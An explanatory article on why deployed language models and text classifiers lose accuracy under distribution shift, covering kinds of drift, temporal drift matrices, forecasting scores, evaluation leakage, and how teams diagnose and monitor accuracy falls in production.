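# Mitigating the loss of accuracy in deployed language models under distribution shift

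## Why a language model loses accuracy after release

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. Developers use language models in chatbots, search tools, spam filters and document sorters. The text a model learns from ends at some date, its training cutoff, but people keep using the model on text written later. By then, new names and topics have appeared, some facts have changed, and a few people may be writing messages to fool the model. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for the difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. This shift usually makes the model less accurate, gradually or suddenly, even though the model has not changed.

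### From training to release

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network text from websites, books and computer code. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The text needs no human labelling, so it can run to trillions of words. Most of what the model learns about grammar, slang or who governs which country comes from pretraining, as a by-product of prediction.

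Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled examples of a task. For a spam filter, these are messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate. For a chatbot, they are requests paired with good answers, usually followed by one or more rounds of training in which the model's own answers receive a reward. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how earlier researchers working on model updates assumed that learning happens in a dedicated stage before deployment and that the results are stored in the weights.

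Many released models still have fixed weights, which all users share until the next version. A model can use extra computation on a hard question, for instance by sampling several answers and comparing them, but Hou and colleagues note that this usually leaves the system unchanged afterward. Unless someone gives it newer text, the model has only the information it had at release.

### Why the score at release is too high

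Developers normally measure accuracy on data held back from training, usually chosen by a random split. For example, they might collect 10,000 labelled messages, shuffle them, train on 8,000 and test on the other 2,000. The test messages are new to the model, but they come from the same months as the training messages, so a scam campaign or news story in the test set probably appears in the training set too. The model loses this advantage after release, because all its training messages were written before the messages it now receives.

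A time-ordered split imitates release more closely, since all the test data are later than all the training data. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) trained each model on one period and tested it only on later ones. It also took the data for tuning the model's settings from the training period, because a developer has no future data to tune on.

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) provides the cleanest comparison of the two splits. It uses about 256,000 reader comments from a large German newspaper, each accepted or rejected by the newspaper's moderators. The researchers trained two classifiers on equal numbers of comments, one using only comments from before the test period and the other using comments from the full time span, including the test months. They tested both on the same comments from the last eight months. The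 classifier whose training data included the test months reached an F1 score of 0.632, and the other reached 0.590. (F1 combines the share of flagged comments that were abusive with the share of abusive comments that were flagged; 1 is perfect.) These were word-count classifiers rather than language models, but little besides the dates of their training comments could explain the gap.

An earlier Google study, *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020), also found that random splits overestimated performance on fresh samples of similar text, in all seven language tasks it tested. Random splits could also rank models in the wrong order. For example, removing one layer from a part-of-speech tagger lowered its score on random splits but raised it on newswire from another source.

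The size of the error depends on the task and the model. In *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026), a fine-tuned language model scored 0.174 on a random split and 0.064 on a split in time order, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unequal test sizes inflated the ratio between the two scores, which fell from 2.7 to 1.75 when the test sets were the same size. The scores were nearly equal when the language model's weights were frozen and only a simple classifier was trained on top, which suggests that fine-tuning on shuffled data had taught the model patterns specific to the period.

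Classifiers sometimes lose little or no accuracy on later text. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) reports that newspaper-article classifiers trained on earlier articles did about as well on 2006–2012 coverage as on a random split. Llama 3.1 scored 77.16 in time order and 77.52 on the random split. The comparison is loose because the two test sets held different articles. Also, Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, so its pretraining had already covered the language of 2006–2012. The time-ordered split therefore held back later labels but not later text. A fair simulation of release has to account for the dates of both the labels and the pretraining text.

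### Three ways the data can change

Write X for an input, such as a message, and Y for the correct output, such as "spam". The data then follow a joint distribution, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) describes which inputs arrive, and P(Y) describes how common each label is. P(Y|X) gives the correct label for a given input, and P(X|Y) describes what inputs with a given label look like. The kinds of shift differ in which of these distributions changes.

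In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In the German comments, for example, the word "corona" was absent before November 2019 and appeared 3,019 times in March and April 2020. An insult aimed at a virologist was as abusive as any other insult, so the moderators' rule could stay the same. A classifier can still fail on such comments because it learned only an approximation of the rule that works on the kinds of text it has seen.

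In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* cites a mailbox in which spam made up between 32% and 90% of a day's mail within a single month. Suppose a word occurs in 10% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail on every day. By Bayes' rule, a message with that word has a 48% chance of being spam when spam is 32% of the mail, and a 95% chance when it is 90%. A filter trained on days with a high share of spam will therefore discard legitimate mail on days with a low share. If the filter's probabilities were accurate originally, a new estimate of the share of spam is enough to correct them without retraining.

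In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now has a different correct label. In the strict definition, P(X) stays the same. A newspaper that raises its threshold for rejecting comments, or has to follow a new hate-speech law, causes concept drift immediately, even if its readers write as before. Some of the old labels are then wrong, and adding more labels made under the old standard won't help. Fernando and Komninos (2026) note in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* that there may be too few new examples to rebuild the model, in which case one option is to use a weighted mix of old and new data.

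The terms are not standard. Many writers, including Justen and colleagues, call any change in P(X, Y) concept drift, with "real" drift for changes in P(Y|X) and "virtual" drift for the rest. Reserving "concept drift" for changes in P(Y|X) is more useful for repairing a model, because it identifies the cases where the old answers have become wrong. In real data, the kinds of drift usually occur together. Fernando and Komninos observe that when P(X) and P(Y|X) both change, the error can rise, fall or stay the same. A steady score therefore does not prove that nothing has changed.

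In question answering, concept drift takes the form of outdated facts. If X is the question "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?", the correct Y changed from Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer on 5 July 2024. A model with a cutoff in June 2024 kept giving the old name, and nothing in the question indicated that the answer had changed. "What is the capital of France?" has the same form, but its answer has stayed the same for generations. Hou and colleagues describe keeping a model current as renewing outdated facts while retaining those that do not change over time. Retaining the unchanged facts is hard because training on new text can degrade what the model has already learned, which is called forgetting. Developers try to limit forgetting by replay, which mixes old data into the update.

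### Drift that nobody intends, and drift that somebody does

The changes described so far are natural drift, meaning they happen independently of the model. Fawcett's account of spam in the early 2000s includes many examples, such as a wave of letters about Nigerian bank accounts and then, in April 2003, a flood of advertisements for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". Each brought its own vocabulary and then faded. Sellers and scammers were following the news and the market, and would have done so even if there had been no spam filters.

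Fawcett separately discusses the other source of change, spammers' responses to filters. Once filters began to look for words such as "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra", which a person can read easily but a simple filter misses. This is an adversarial input, text written or altered to make a model err. It may look like ordinary covariate shift, since the inputs are new and a person would still classify them the same way, but here the filter itself prompts the change.

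Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter adds up the evidence from a message's features and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer, whom they assume to know the filter, can lower the total by changing features, for instance by misspelling a telling word or adding innocent ones, but each change has a cost. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message under the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. The filter therefore receives A(x) instead of the message x that its designer expected, and the function A depends on the filter. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that learning methods made for ordinary concept drift allow the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier. The spammer's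 costs also give a defender some leverage, because a message garbled too far no longer sells anything. A filter can succeed without being unbeatable if it makes evasion cost more than delivery is worth.

When an attacker causes the shift, retraining the model leads the attacker to change tactics. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) gives the example of a spammer who changes "cheap" to "che4p". Once the designer retrains the filter on the new spam, "che4p" becomes a sign of spam, and the spammer needs another spelling. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), spammers in 2005 began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not detect it, and added random noise to the images once defences against that appeared. Last month's data are a fair guide to next month's under natural drift, but against an attacker they show which attacks have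 just stopped working. Adversarial training, in which developers add examples of attacks to the training data, has the same limit because it covers only the attacks they thought to include.

Software has now shortened the cycle. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a toolkit that tests fraudulent emails against spam filters and automatically rewrites the blocked ones until they get through.

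The two causes are hard to separate once accuracy has fallen. In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, caught 98% of the spam in a held-out part of an old collection of text messages, but only 7% of the spam that people had reported between 2020 and 2023. New products, new evasions and a different way of gathering the messages could each account for part of the drop, but how much each contributed can't be determined from the overall figure.

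### Level and slope

Two models can lose accuracy at different rates, which a single score doesn't show. Level is a model's accuracy at its training cutoff, and slope is how fast its accuracy falls on later data. If the fall is steady, accuracy after t years is the level minus the slope times t. For example, a hypothetical model A might start at 92% and lose 4 points a year, while model B starts at 88% and loses 1.5 points a year.

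| Years after cutoff | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| 1 | 88.0% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 83.5% |

The lines cross after 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 years, which is the difference in starting level divided by the difference in slope. A is the better choice for a team that replaces its model every year, and B for a team that expects to leave its model alone for five years. Over three years the two nearly tie, with A averaging 86.0% and B 85.75%, although B is 3.5 points ahead by the end.

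Crossings like this do occur. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained many kinds of network on data up to successive dates and tested each on later data. On Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict the star rating, the networks that read words in order had the lowest error at the cutoff, but their error also grew fastest. Far enough past the cutoff, the ranking reversed, and a plain network that ignores word order was steadier. Averaged over all the later periods, though, the order-reading networks still had slightly lower error, much as model A does over three years. On a second text task, sorting scientific abstracts by subject, most of the models started with similar accuracy and lost it at similar rates, so there was no trade-off. All of these were small networks built on representations from older language models. The results show that a model that starts out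 more accurate can also lose accuracy faster, but not how often this happens in today's large models. Accuracy also rarely falls in a straight line, as the pandemic comments suggest.

### What a remedy can claim

A proposed remedy may raise the level, flatten the slope, make updates cheaper or protect against attack, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. If a change to model A lifts its starting accuracy from 92% to 94%, it still loses 4 points a year and still falls behind B, though later (after 2.4 years). Halving A's slope would not change its score on release day, so a test that day would find no benefit. Cheaper updates change neither the level nor the slope, but they can matter more than both because they allow more frequent updates. If each update brings A back to 92%, its accuracy never drops below 88% with one update a year, or below 90% with two. The table does not cover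 attacks, since its lines describe data that nobody wrote with the model in mind.

Researchers have proposed four kinds of remedy. Training on recent data moves the cutoff forward, which is meant to raise accuracy on current text but not to slow the decline after the new cutoff. Reordering the training data, for instance by putting the newest text last, is meant to raise accuracy without adding data. Increasing capacity, usually by adding parameters, is meant to raise accuracy from the start, and any claim that it also slows the decline needs separate evidence. Reserving some parameters for suspected attacks, while all inputs share the rest, is meant to protect the model against adversarial inputs.

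Other methods need little or no retraining. Retrieval finds current documents and places them in the model's input. It is meant to reduce the computation needed for updates, since replacing a document takes far less than training a model. Weight arithmetic is meant to do the same by adding and subtracting the weights of existing models. Date-aware models receive each text along with its date. They are meant to lose accuracy more slowly, on the reasoning that a model that can tell one year's answers from another's should do better on a year it has not seen.

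## Measuring how accuracy changes over time

To measure how quickly a model's accuracy changes, a team needs its scores on test data from several periods. The team also needs scores from versions of the model with different training cutoffs, to tell whether accuracy fell because the training data is out of date or because the test became harder. Researchers arrange these scores in a temporal drift matrix, with one row for each cutoff and one column for each test period.

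### Building a drift matrix

Holzinger and Colletti used the following procedure:

1. Keep the date of every example.
2. Cut the timeline into periods, each with enough examples to test on. They used years for scientific abstracts and half-years for Amazon reviews.
3. Split each period once, with 70% of its examples for training and 30% for testing.
4. For each period i, train a model on the training examples from every period up to and including i.
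5. Test every model on every period, and write the score of model i on period j in cell M(i,j).

For periods after a model's cutoff, the researchers tested on all the examples, since the model had trained on none of them. They also trained each text model three times from different random starting points and averaged the scores, because two runs on the same data rarely give exactly the same result.

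Here is a hypothetical matrix for a message classifier, with accuracy in percent:

| Trained on data through | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90 | 86 | 81 |
| 2024 | 89 | 91 | 87 |
| 2025 | 86 | 90 | 92 |

The diagonal shows each model's level. The levels are 90, 91 and 92, which average 91. The cells to the right of the diagonal show each model's accuracy after its cutoff. The 2023 model lost 4 points in its first year and 5 in its second, so its slope is 4.5 points a year.

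Holzinger and Colletti summarise a matrix by its "decay", the average of the diagonal minus the average of all the cells to its right. Here that is 91 − 84.7 = 6.3 points. Decay is not a yearly rate, and it usually grows with the number of years in the matrix, because a larger matrix has more cells far from the diagonal. Averaging the cells separately for each gap between cutoff and test is clearer, and gives 91% with no gap, 86.5% after one year and 81% after two.

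The cells to the left of the diagonal show accuracy on older data. Accuracy on the 2023 messages fell from 90% to 89% to 86% as the cutoff moved forward, which matters if people still send the classifier old documents. If each model is made by training the previous one further on the new year's data, the 4-point loss is forgetting. If the team retrains from scratch on all the years, accuracy may have fallen because the old messages became a smaller share of the training data. The team should therefore fill the matrix using the kind of update it plans to use in practice.

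Along a row, the test messages change as well as the age of the model. If the 2025 messages were harder for every model, the 2023 model would score lower on them even if its age made no difference. Reading down a column keeps the test messages the same. On the 2025 messages, the 2023 model scores 81% and the 2025 model scores 92%, so the up-to-date model is 11 points better. Some of that difference may come from the 2025 model having three years of training data instead of one. Training every model on the same number of examples removes that advantage.

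In *Building for Tomorrow*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) measured how accuracy changes over time by training each classifier on a single year, with the same amount of data and mix of labels for every year. They then averaged the scores by the number of years between the training and test data. With four years of data, three pairs of years are one year apart but only one pair is three years apart, so the average for the longest gap is the least reliable.

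Few teams can retrain a large language model for every period. A team with only one version has only one row, so it can't compare results down a column unless the developer also offers versions with other cutoffs.

### Whether accurate models fall faster

Holzinger and Colletti filled matrices for the reviews, the abstracts and a third dataset of 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, which the networks had to classify by sex. Some of their networks learned the task from the dated examples. Others were frozen encoders, which are pretrained networks such as BERT whose weights the researchers left unchanged while training a small classifier on their output.

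On the portraits, the networks that were most accurate in their own period lost the most points later. The table shows four of the 21 networks. The last column, an added calculation, shows what share of its advantage over guessing each network lost. Guessing would score 50%, because the two sexes were about equally common.

| Network | Own period | Later years | Points lost | Share of advantage lost |
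|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Small plain network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt, frozen | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| DINOv3, frozen | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

The convolutional network, which detects small local patterns, lost the most percentage points of accuracy but was still the most accurate of all 21 networks on later years. The networks that lost fewer points had started with lower accuracy. Eight of the nine frozen encoders lost a larger share of their advantage than the convolutional network did, so their smaller drops in points are weak evidence that they keep their accuracy better over time.

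The Amazon results are similar. The error here is the squared difference between the predicted and actual star rating, averaged so that each rating counts equally. It grew by up to 0.128 for the recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, and by 0.043 to 0.099 for the frozen encoders. But the frozen encoders started with larger errors. A small Transformer trained on the task had the lowest average error on later reviews, 0.776, compared with 0.849 for the best frozen encoder, DeBERTa-v3.

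The frozen DeBERTa-v3 encoder was the steadiest model on the reviews but one of the least steady on the abstracts, where it lost 6.5 points of accuracy, compared with about 3 for the networks trained on the task. Freezing an encoder therefore doesn't guarantee that accuracy will decline slowly.

Holzinger and Colletti propose that accurate networks pick up details peculiar to the period of their training data, and that these details are the first to stop being useful. For the portraits, they mapped which pixels most affected the output. A convolutional network trained on portraits through 1970 depended mainly on two small spots at the eyes, while a plain network used the whole picture. The explanation is plausible, but the families of networks differed in size as well as design, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

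Alkhalifa and colleagues' results make choosing a model simpler. In their experiments with BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and older classifiers, the model that did best in its own year usually stayed best at other time gaps too. This conflicts only partly with Holzinger and Colletti's results, because the models that did best early on reviews were overtaken only far from the cutoff. A team that will leave a model in place for years should therefore check the cells of its matrix with long time gaps.

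### Measuring the age of pretraining text

In those text experiments, the pretrained encoder stayed the same while the date of the labelled data changed. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, changed the date of the pretraining text instead. They trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year of each of three large collections of web pages, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. Every model had the same design and trained on about 8.2 billion tokens, so later models did not benefit from more data.

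They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the token that comes next. Write L(s,t) for the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s. Some years' text is harder to predict than others', so they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

excess loss = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

Suppose a 2015 model has a loss of 3.10 on text from 2020, and a 2020 model has a loss of 3.00 on the same text. The 2015 model's excess loss is 0.10, regardless of its loss on 2015 text. This compares models down a column of the drift matrix, using loss instead of accuracy.

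In all three collections, excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training year and the test year. It was also higher when a model trained on an earlier year was tested on a later one than in the reverse case. Deployed models are always used on data from after their training period, so a team that trains on new data and tests on old data will tend to underestimate the fall in accuracy.

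Part of the difference between the directions may come from how the collections were dated. Each page's year is the year a crawler copied it, and some of the pages copied in 2020 had been online for years, so a model trained on 2020 pages had probably seen a good deal of older writing. The crawler also began to reach many more websites in 2017, and the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. The experiment shows that models do worse on web collections from other years, but some of that drop comes from changes in how pages were collected rather than changes in writing.

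### When accuracy rises

Accuracy is sometimes higher on data from after the training cutoff than on data from the cutoff year. When Holzinger and Colletti trained 21 networks on portraits up to 1978, 18 of them classified portraits from later years more accurately than portraits from 1978. The large convolutional network scored 85.9% on 1978 and 91.4% on the later years. When trained on portraits up to 1944, it scored 97.1% on portraits from 1944, so the 1978 portraits were probably just hard to classify.

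Alkhalifa and colleagues trained classifiers to tell one-star from five-star Amazon book reviews, using reviews from 2000 to 2018. The classifiers did as well or slightly better on later years, even with a gap of more than a decade. On tweets about gender equality, the best model's score fell by more than 10% over five years. The vocabulary of the book reviews shrank over time, so early reviews already contained most of the words in later ones, while the tweets kept gaining new words.

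A team that has recent text but no recent labels can roughly check for a loss of accuracy by comparing vocabularies. The measure is the number of distinct words that appear in both the training text and the recent text, divided by the number that appear only in the recent text. Across pairs of years, this ratio had a correlation of about 0.5 with the classifier's score in all three of Alkhalifa and colleagues' datasets. That correlation is strong enough to suggest which data need attention, but too weak for the ratio to replace a labelled test.

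Newer models show both patterns. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026, without web access. On questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, both versions did better on the more recent articles. When matching citations to scientific papers from 2012 to 2025, both did worse on the more recent papers. The news articles appeared years before the model did, so those scores would lie to the left of the diagonal in a drift matrix and are not evidence that GPT-5.6 stays accurate after its release.

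A model's accuracy can rise over time even as it falls behind that of a newly trained model. Suppose an old classifier goes from 90% to 93% because this year's messages are easier, while a classifier trained this year scores 97% on them. A team should therefore test for a change in either direction, and compare the old model with a newer one before deciding that the old one needs no update.

### Predicting the next score

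Developers often average accuracy over test examples from many years, but that average is a poor guide to future accuracy if scores change over time. To measure how poor a guide it is, Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families on 12 datasets of dated examples, covering tasks such as classifying patents, answering medical questions and rating software vulnerabilities. For each model and dataset, they predicted the score on the next year's data using only the scores on earlier years' data, then compared the prediction with the actual score.

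| Prediction method | Average error, yearly | Average error, monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Straight line through past scores | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Most recent score | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

Using last year's score as the forecast gave about a third less error than using the average of all past scores. Forecasts got steadily worse as the score used got older, for gaps of up to eight years. In the yearly test, a straight line fitted to past scores did worse than last year's score, which suggests that projecting a slope several years ahead is risky. In the monthly test, the forecasting methods did better than the most recent score, probably because a single month's score is based on fewer examples and is therefore noisier.

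The advantage was larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems dated by their release. There, using the latest month's score cut the error by 45%. Many of the problems came out before the models' training cutoffs, so they might have been in the training data. When the researchers used only months after each model's cutoff, for both the past and the predicted scores, the reduction was still 39%.

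The choice of average can also lead a team to pick the wrong model. On one dataset, where models assigned scientific papers to subjects, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average of past scores in all 11 years tested. Yet Qwen3 32B, running in its slower reasoning mode, performed best in 10 of those years. Qwen3 had overtaken Llama on the newer papers, but the older papers still outweighed them in the average.

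In the monthly test, the latest score predicted accuracy better than the long-run average did, but it was worse at picking the best model. Much of its advantage in prediction came from months that were easy or hard for all 19 models. Getting those months right improves the prediction for every model but doesn't change which model ranks first. When the researchers removed the errors that all the models shared, the latest score's advantage over the average fell from 20% to 3%.

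These results show that recent test data predict near-future accuracy better than old test data do. Each model stayed the same throughout, and many of the test examples were older than its cutoff, so the results don't show how much accuracy a newer model would gain.

### Separating drift from an overused test

A model can also do worse on new data because its developers overfit to the test set. If researchers keep choosing designs that score well on the same examples, they may end up with models that do well on those examples and little else. Such models will score lower on a new test even if language has not changed.

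Liu and Ritter (2023), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, tried to separate the two explanations. A named entity tagger marks the names of people, places and organisations in text. For two decades, researchers had trained and compared taggers on the CoNLL-2003 dataset, whose test articles came from Reuters news in December 1996. Liu and Ritter labelled a new test set of Reuters articles from 5 to 7 December 2020, with almost as many words as the old one. To check that their labelling was consistent with the original, they mixed in articles from the old test set and relabelled them. Their labels had an F1 score of 95.5 against the original ones.

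They then trained more than 20 taggers on the old training data and tested them on both sets. The results below are F1 scores out of 100.

| Tagger | 1996 articles | 2020 articles |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 91.0 | 72.6 |
| ELMo | 92.4 | 87.1 |
| BERT, large | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| RoBERTa, large | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| LUKE | 94.3 | 95.3 |

The 1996 scores are within about 3 points of each other, while the 2020 scores differ by more than 22 points, a spread no one could have predicted from the old test alone.

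Liu and Ritter fitted a line through the taggers' scores and found that each extra point on the old test went with 2.73 extra points on the new one. If the field had been overfitting to the old test, that gain should have been less than one point. This is good evidence that the progress was real, but it doesn't completely rule out overfitting, because the later taggers also had newer pretraining text, which would make the line steeper by itself.

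Liu and Ritter's other check removed the difference in dates. They shuffled the original articles into new training and test sets, both from the same period. Overfitted taggers should have scored lower on the new test set, but most scored slightly higher, including the BiLSTM-CRF tagger, which had lost 20% of its score on the 2020 articles. Liu and Ritter had the resources for only one such reshuffle, and it may have produced an easy test set, but a slightly easy one would be unlikely to hide a problem as large as 20%.

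Liu and Ritter found more direct evidence of drift by changing the date of the pretraining text. They replaced ELMo's pretraining text, mostly news from 2007 to 2011, with news from 2016 to 2019, and kept the labelled training data the same. The relative drop in ELMo's score on the 2020 articles shrank from 5.7% to 1.4%.

The taggers are now old, but the method still works for any test that developers have used for years. Developers can build one new test from the old period and another from the present, and see on which one the score falls. Liu and Ritter had no tagger trained on labels from 2020, so although RoBERTa's steady score shows that it still worked on modern news, new labels might have improved it.

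### How the questions affect the result

For large language models, the size of the drop in accuracy after the cutoff also depends on how the test questions are written. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) showed this with two kinds of question made from the same mathematics and physics papers. The papers dated from May 2023 to June 2025, a period that began before and ended after the cutoffs of all eight models tested.

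For one set, a language model turned theorems from the papers into 1,643 problems that needed several steps of reasoning. The eight models' accuracy was 2.2 points higher, on average, on problems from papers published after their cutoffs. For the other set, the researchers removed key terms from the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill in the blanks. Three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the later papers. On a similar set made from an earlier collection of papers, the scores of three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

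Zhang and colleagues got a similar result by rewording existing tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on LiveCodeBench problems released after their cutoffs. When a language model rewrote 400 of the problems so that the same solutions still worked, they no longer did clearly worse on the later ones. Rewording questions about news events on Wikipedia had a less consistent effect. GPT-4o-mini's fall shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0, and GPT-4's fall of 1.0 point became a rise of 2.8.

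The likely reason is that a model can fill in a blank by remembering the original sentence, which helps only if that sentence was in its training data. The researchers tested this on OLMo 2, whose training data are public, using 40 papers known to be in those data. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most affected each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones, which is a large difference, though the sample is small.

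The rise on the reasoning problems is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the later papers may have contained easier results. They had no model trained on the later papers to compare with, so they could not rule out that the problems became easier as the models' knowledge went out of date. A team testing its own system should therefore write the questions for every period in the same way and make them resemble what users ask. A test of remembered wording will overstate the fall in accuracy for users who supply their own documents, and a test of reasoning alone may miss it for users who ask about recent events.

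If a model saw some of the test answers in training, its score before the cutoff is too high, and the fall afterwards looks steeper than it is. An update can't restore accuracy that the model never had. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed that accuracy can also fall without any leak, although many researchers treat a fall at the cutoff as a sign of leaked answers. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. They attribute this to models knowing more about the period close to their cutoff, so that forecasts get worse as that period recedes.

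Zhang and Stadie also proved that a team can't tell this ordinary ageing from leaked answers using scores alone, however many questions it collects. Knowing the exact cutoff date can help. Ordinary knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised answers stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error at that date points to a leak.

Another way to estimate the effect of leaked answers is to compare the model with a second one that has seen none of them. Suppose the first model's error rises by 0.05 between the questions before its cutoff and those after it, and the second model's error rises by 0.03 on the same questions. The remaining 0.02 is the estimated effect of the leak. This estimate is reliable only if the two models are well matched. If the second model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, its error will barely change, and the estimate will wrongly include the rise in error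 caused by the first model's outdated knowledge.

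## Finding the cause of a fall in a deployed system

A team can see from dated test scores that accuracy has fallen, but not why. The cause matters because retraining on recent text won't repair a broken prompt, and reverting a prompt won't teach a model new names. It makes sense to begin with the causes that are cheapest to check and undo:

1. Rerun a frozen test set to look for changes in the software, the prompt, the model or the scoring.
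2. Compare recent inputs and outputs with older ones to see where the traffic has changed.
3. Label a random sample of live traffic to find out whether accuracy fell, and on which inputs.
4. Read the errors for correct answers that have changed and for signs of attack.

### Ruling out changes to the system

A frozen test set is a fixed collection of inputs and correct answers that the team saves at release, along with the model's outputs. Because the inputs stay the same, drift in the traffic can't lower the score. If the score falls by more than random variation between runs would explain, something in the system or the scoring has changed.

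The test should run through the whole product. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that the model had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product, none of which affected the API that other developers' programs use to reach the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A new line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, limited the length of answers. The changes reached different users on different dates, so they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, though one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop from the prompt change. A frozen test of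 short, new conversations would have missed the bug in idle sessions, so the set should also cover unusual ways people use the product.

A company that rents a model through an API also has to consider whether the provider has changed the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 API endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. Because these probabilities vary slightly between requests, they compared averages over 24 requests. They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from seven providers. No provider confirmed what had changed, and the method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, so many of the changes may not have affected accuracy. But the check costs only about 14 cents a year per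 endpoint, and a suspected change is a good reason to rerun the frozen test. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway returned probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the output text.

The team should compare old and new outputs case by case, as well as the total scores. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise average accuracy and still break cases that used to work. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted on every task which cases would break.

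Scoring can change too. To check whether the label guidelines have changed, the team can ask its current labellers to relabel some old examples without seeing the old labels, much as Liu and Ritter did with news articles from 1996. If a language model grades the answers, the team should save some old answers and have the model grade them again. The monitoring system in *MOSS* (2026) keeps a history of its judge's scores because the provider may replace the judge model without notice.

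### What a team can watch without labels

If the frozen test score is steady, the next step is to check live traffic. This traffic usually arrives without correct answers, so teams monitor signals that don't require them.

| Signal | What the team compares over time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | Length, language, vocabulary | Familiar inputs whose correct answer has changed |
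| Embedding distance | Meaning of old and new texts | Small changes in wording that reverse the answer |
| Confidence | Probability the model gives its chosen answer | Confident errors |
| Output mix | Share of inputs given each label | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure of the distance between two sets of embeddings, is the average similarity among old texts plus the average similarity among new texts, minus twice the average similarity between old and new texts. It is close to zero if the two sets come from the same distribution.

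Some monitors raise alarms when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested several on census records, drawing each day's batch from the same data as the reference. One was the population stability index, which sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up (q − p) ln(q/p) across them, where p is a bin's old share and q its new share. With 10 bins and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches had 50 records, and on fewer than two days when they had 200. This happens because random variation alone gives an average index of about 9/n for a batch of n records, or 0.18 for a batch of 50. Maximum mean discrepancy gave almost no false alarms but missed nearly all the changes Singh introduced. A team should therefore test its thresholds on months when it knows accuracy was steady.

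Even a correct alarm doesn't mean that accuracy has fallen. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2026) simulates faults in a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. In one week, a fault removed profile data for a large share of customers, but repairing it would have improved accuracy only a little. A change in the payment codes mattered more. The paper also points out that the same shift in the inputs can have very different causes. Recorded listening falls if customers lose interest, which makes them more likely to leave, but it also falls if a database error records their plays as zero. The team might need to retrain the model in the first case, but in the second it should just fix the database error.

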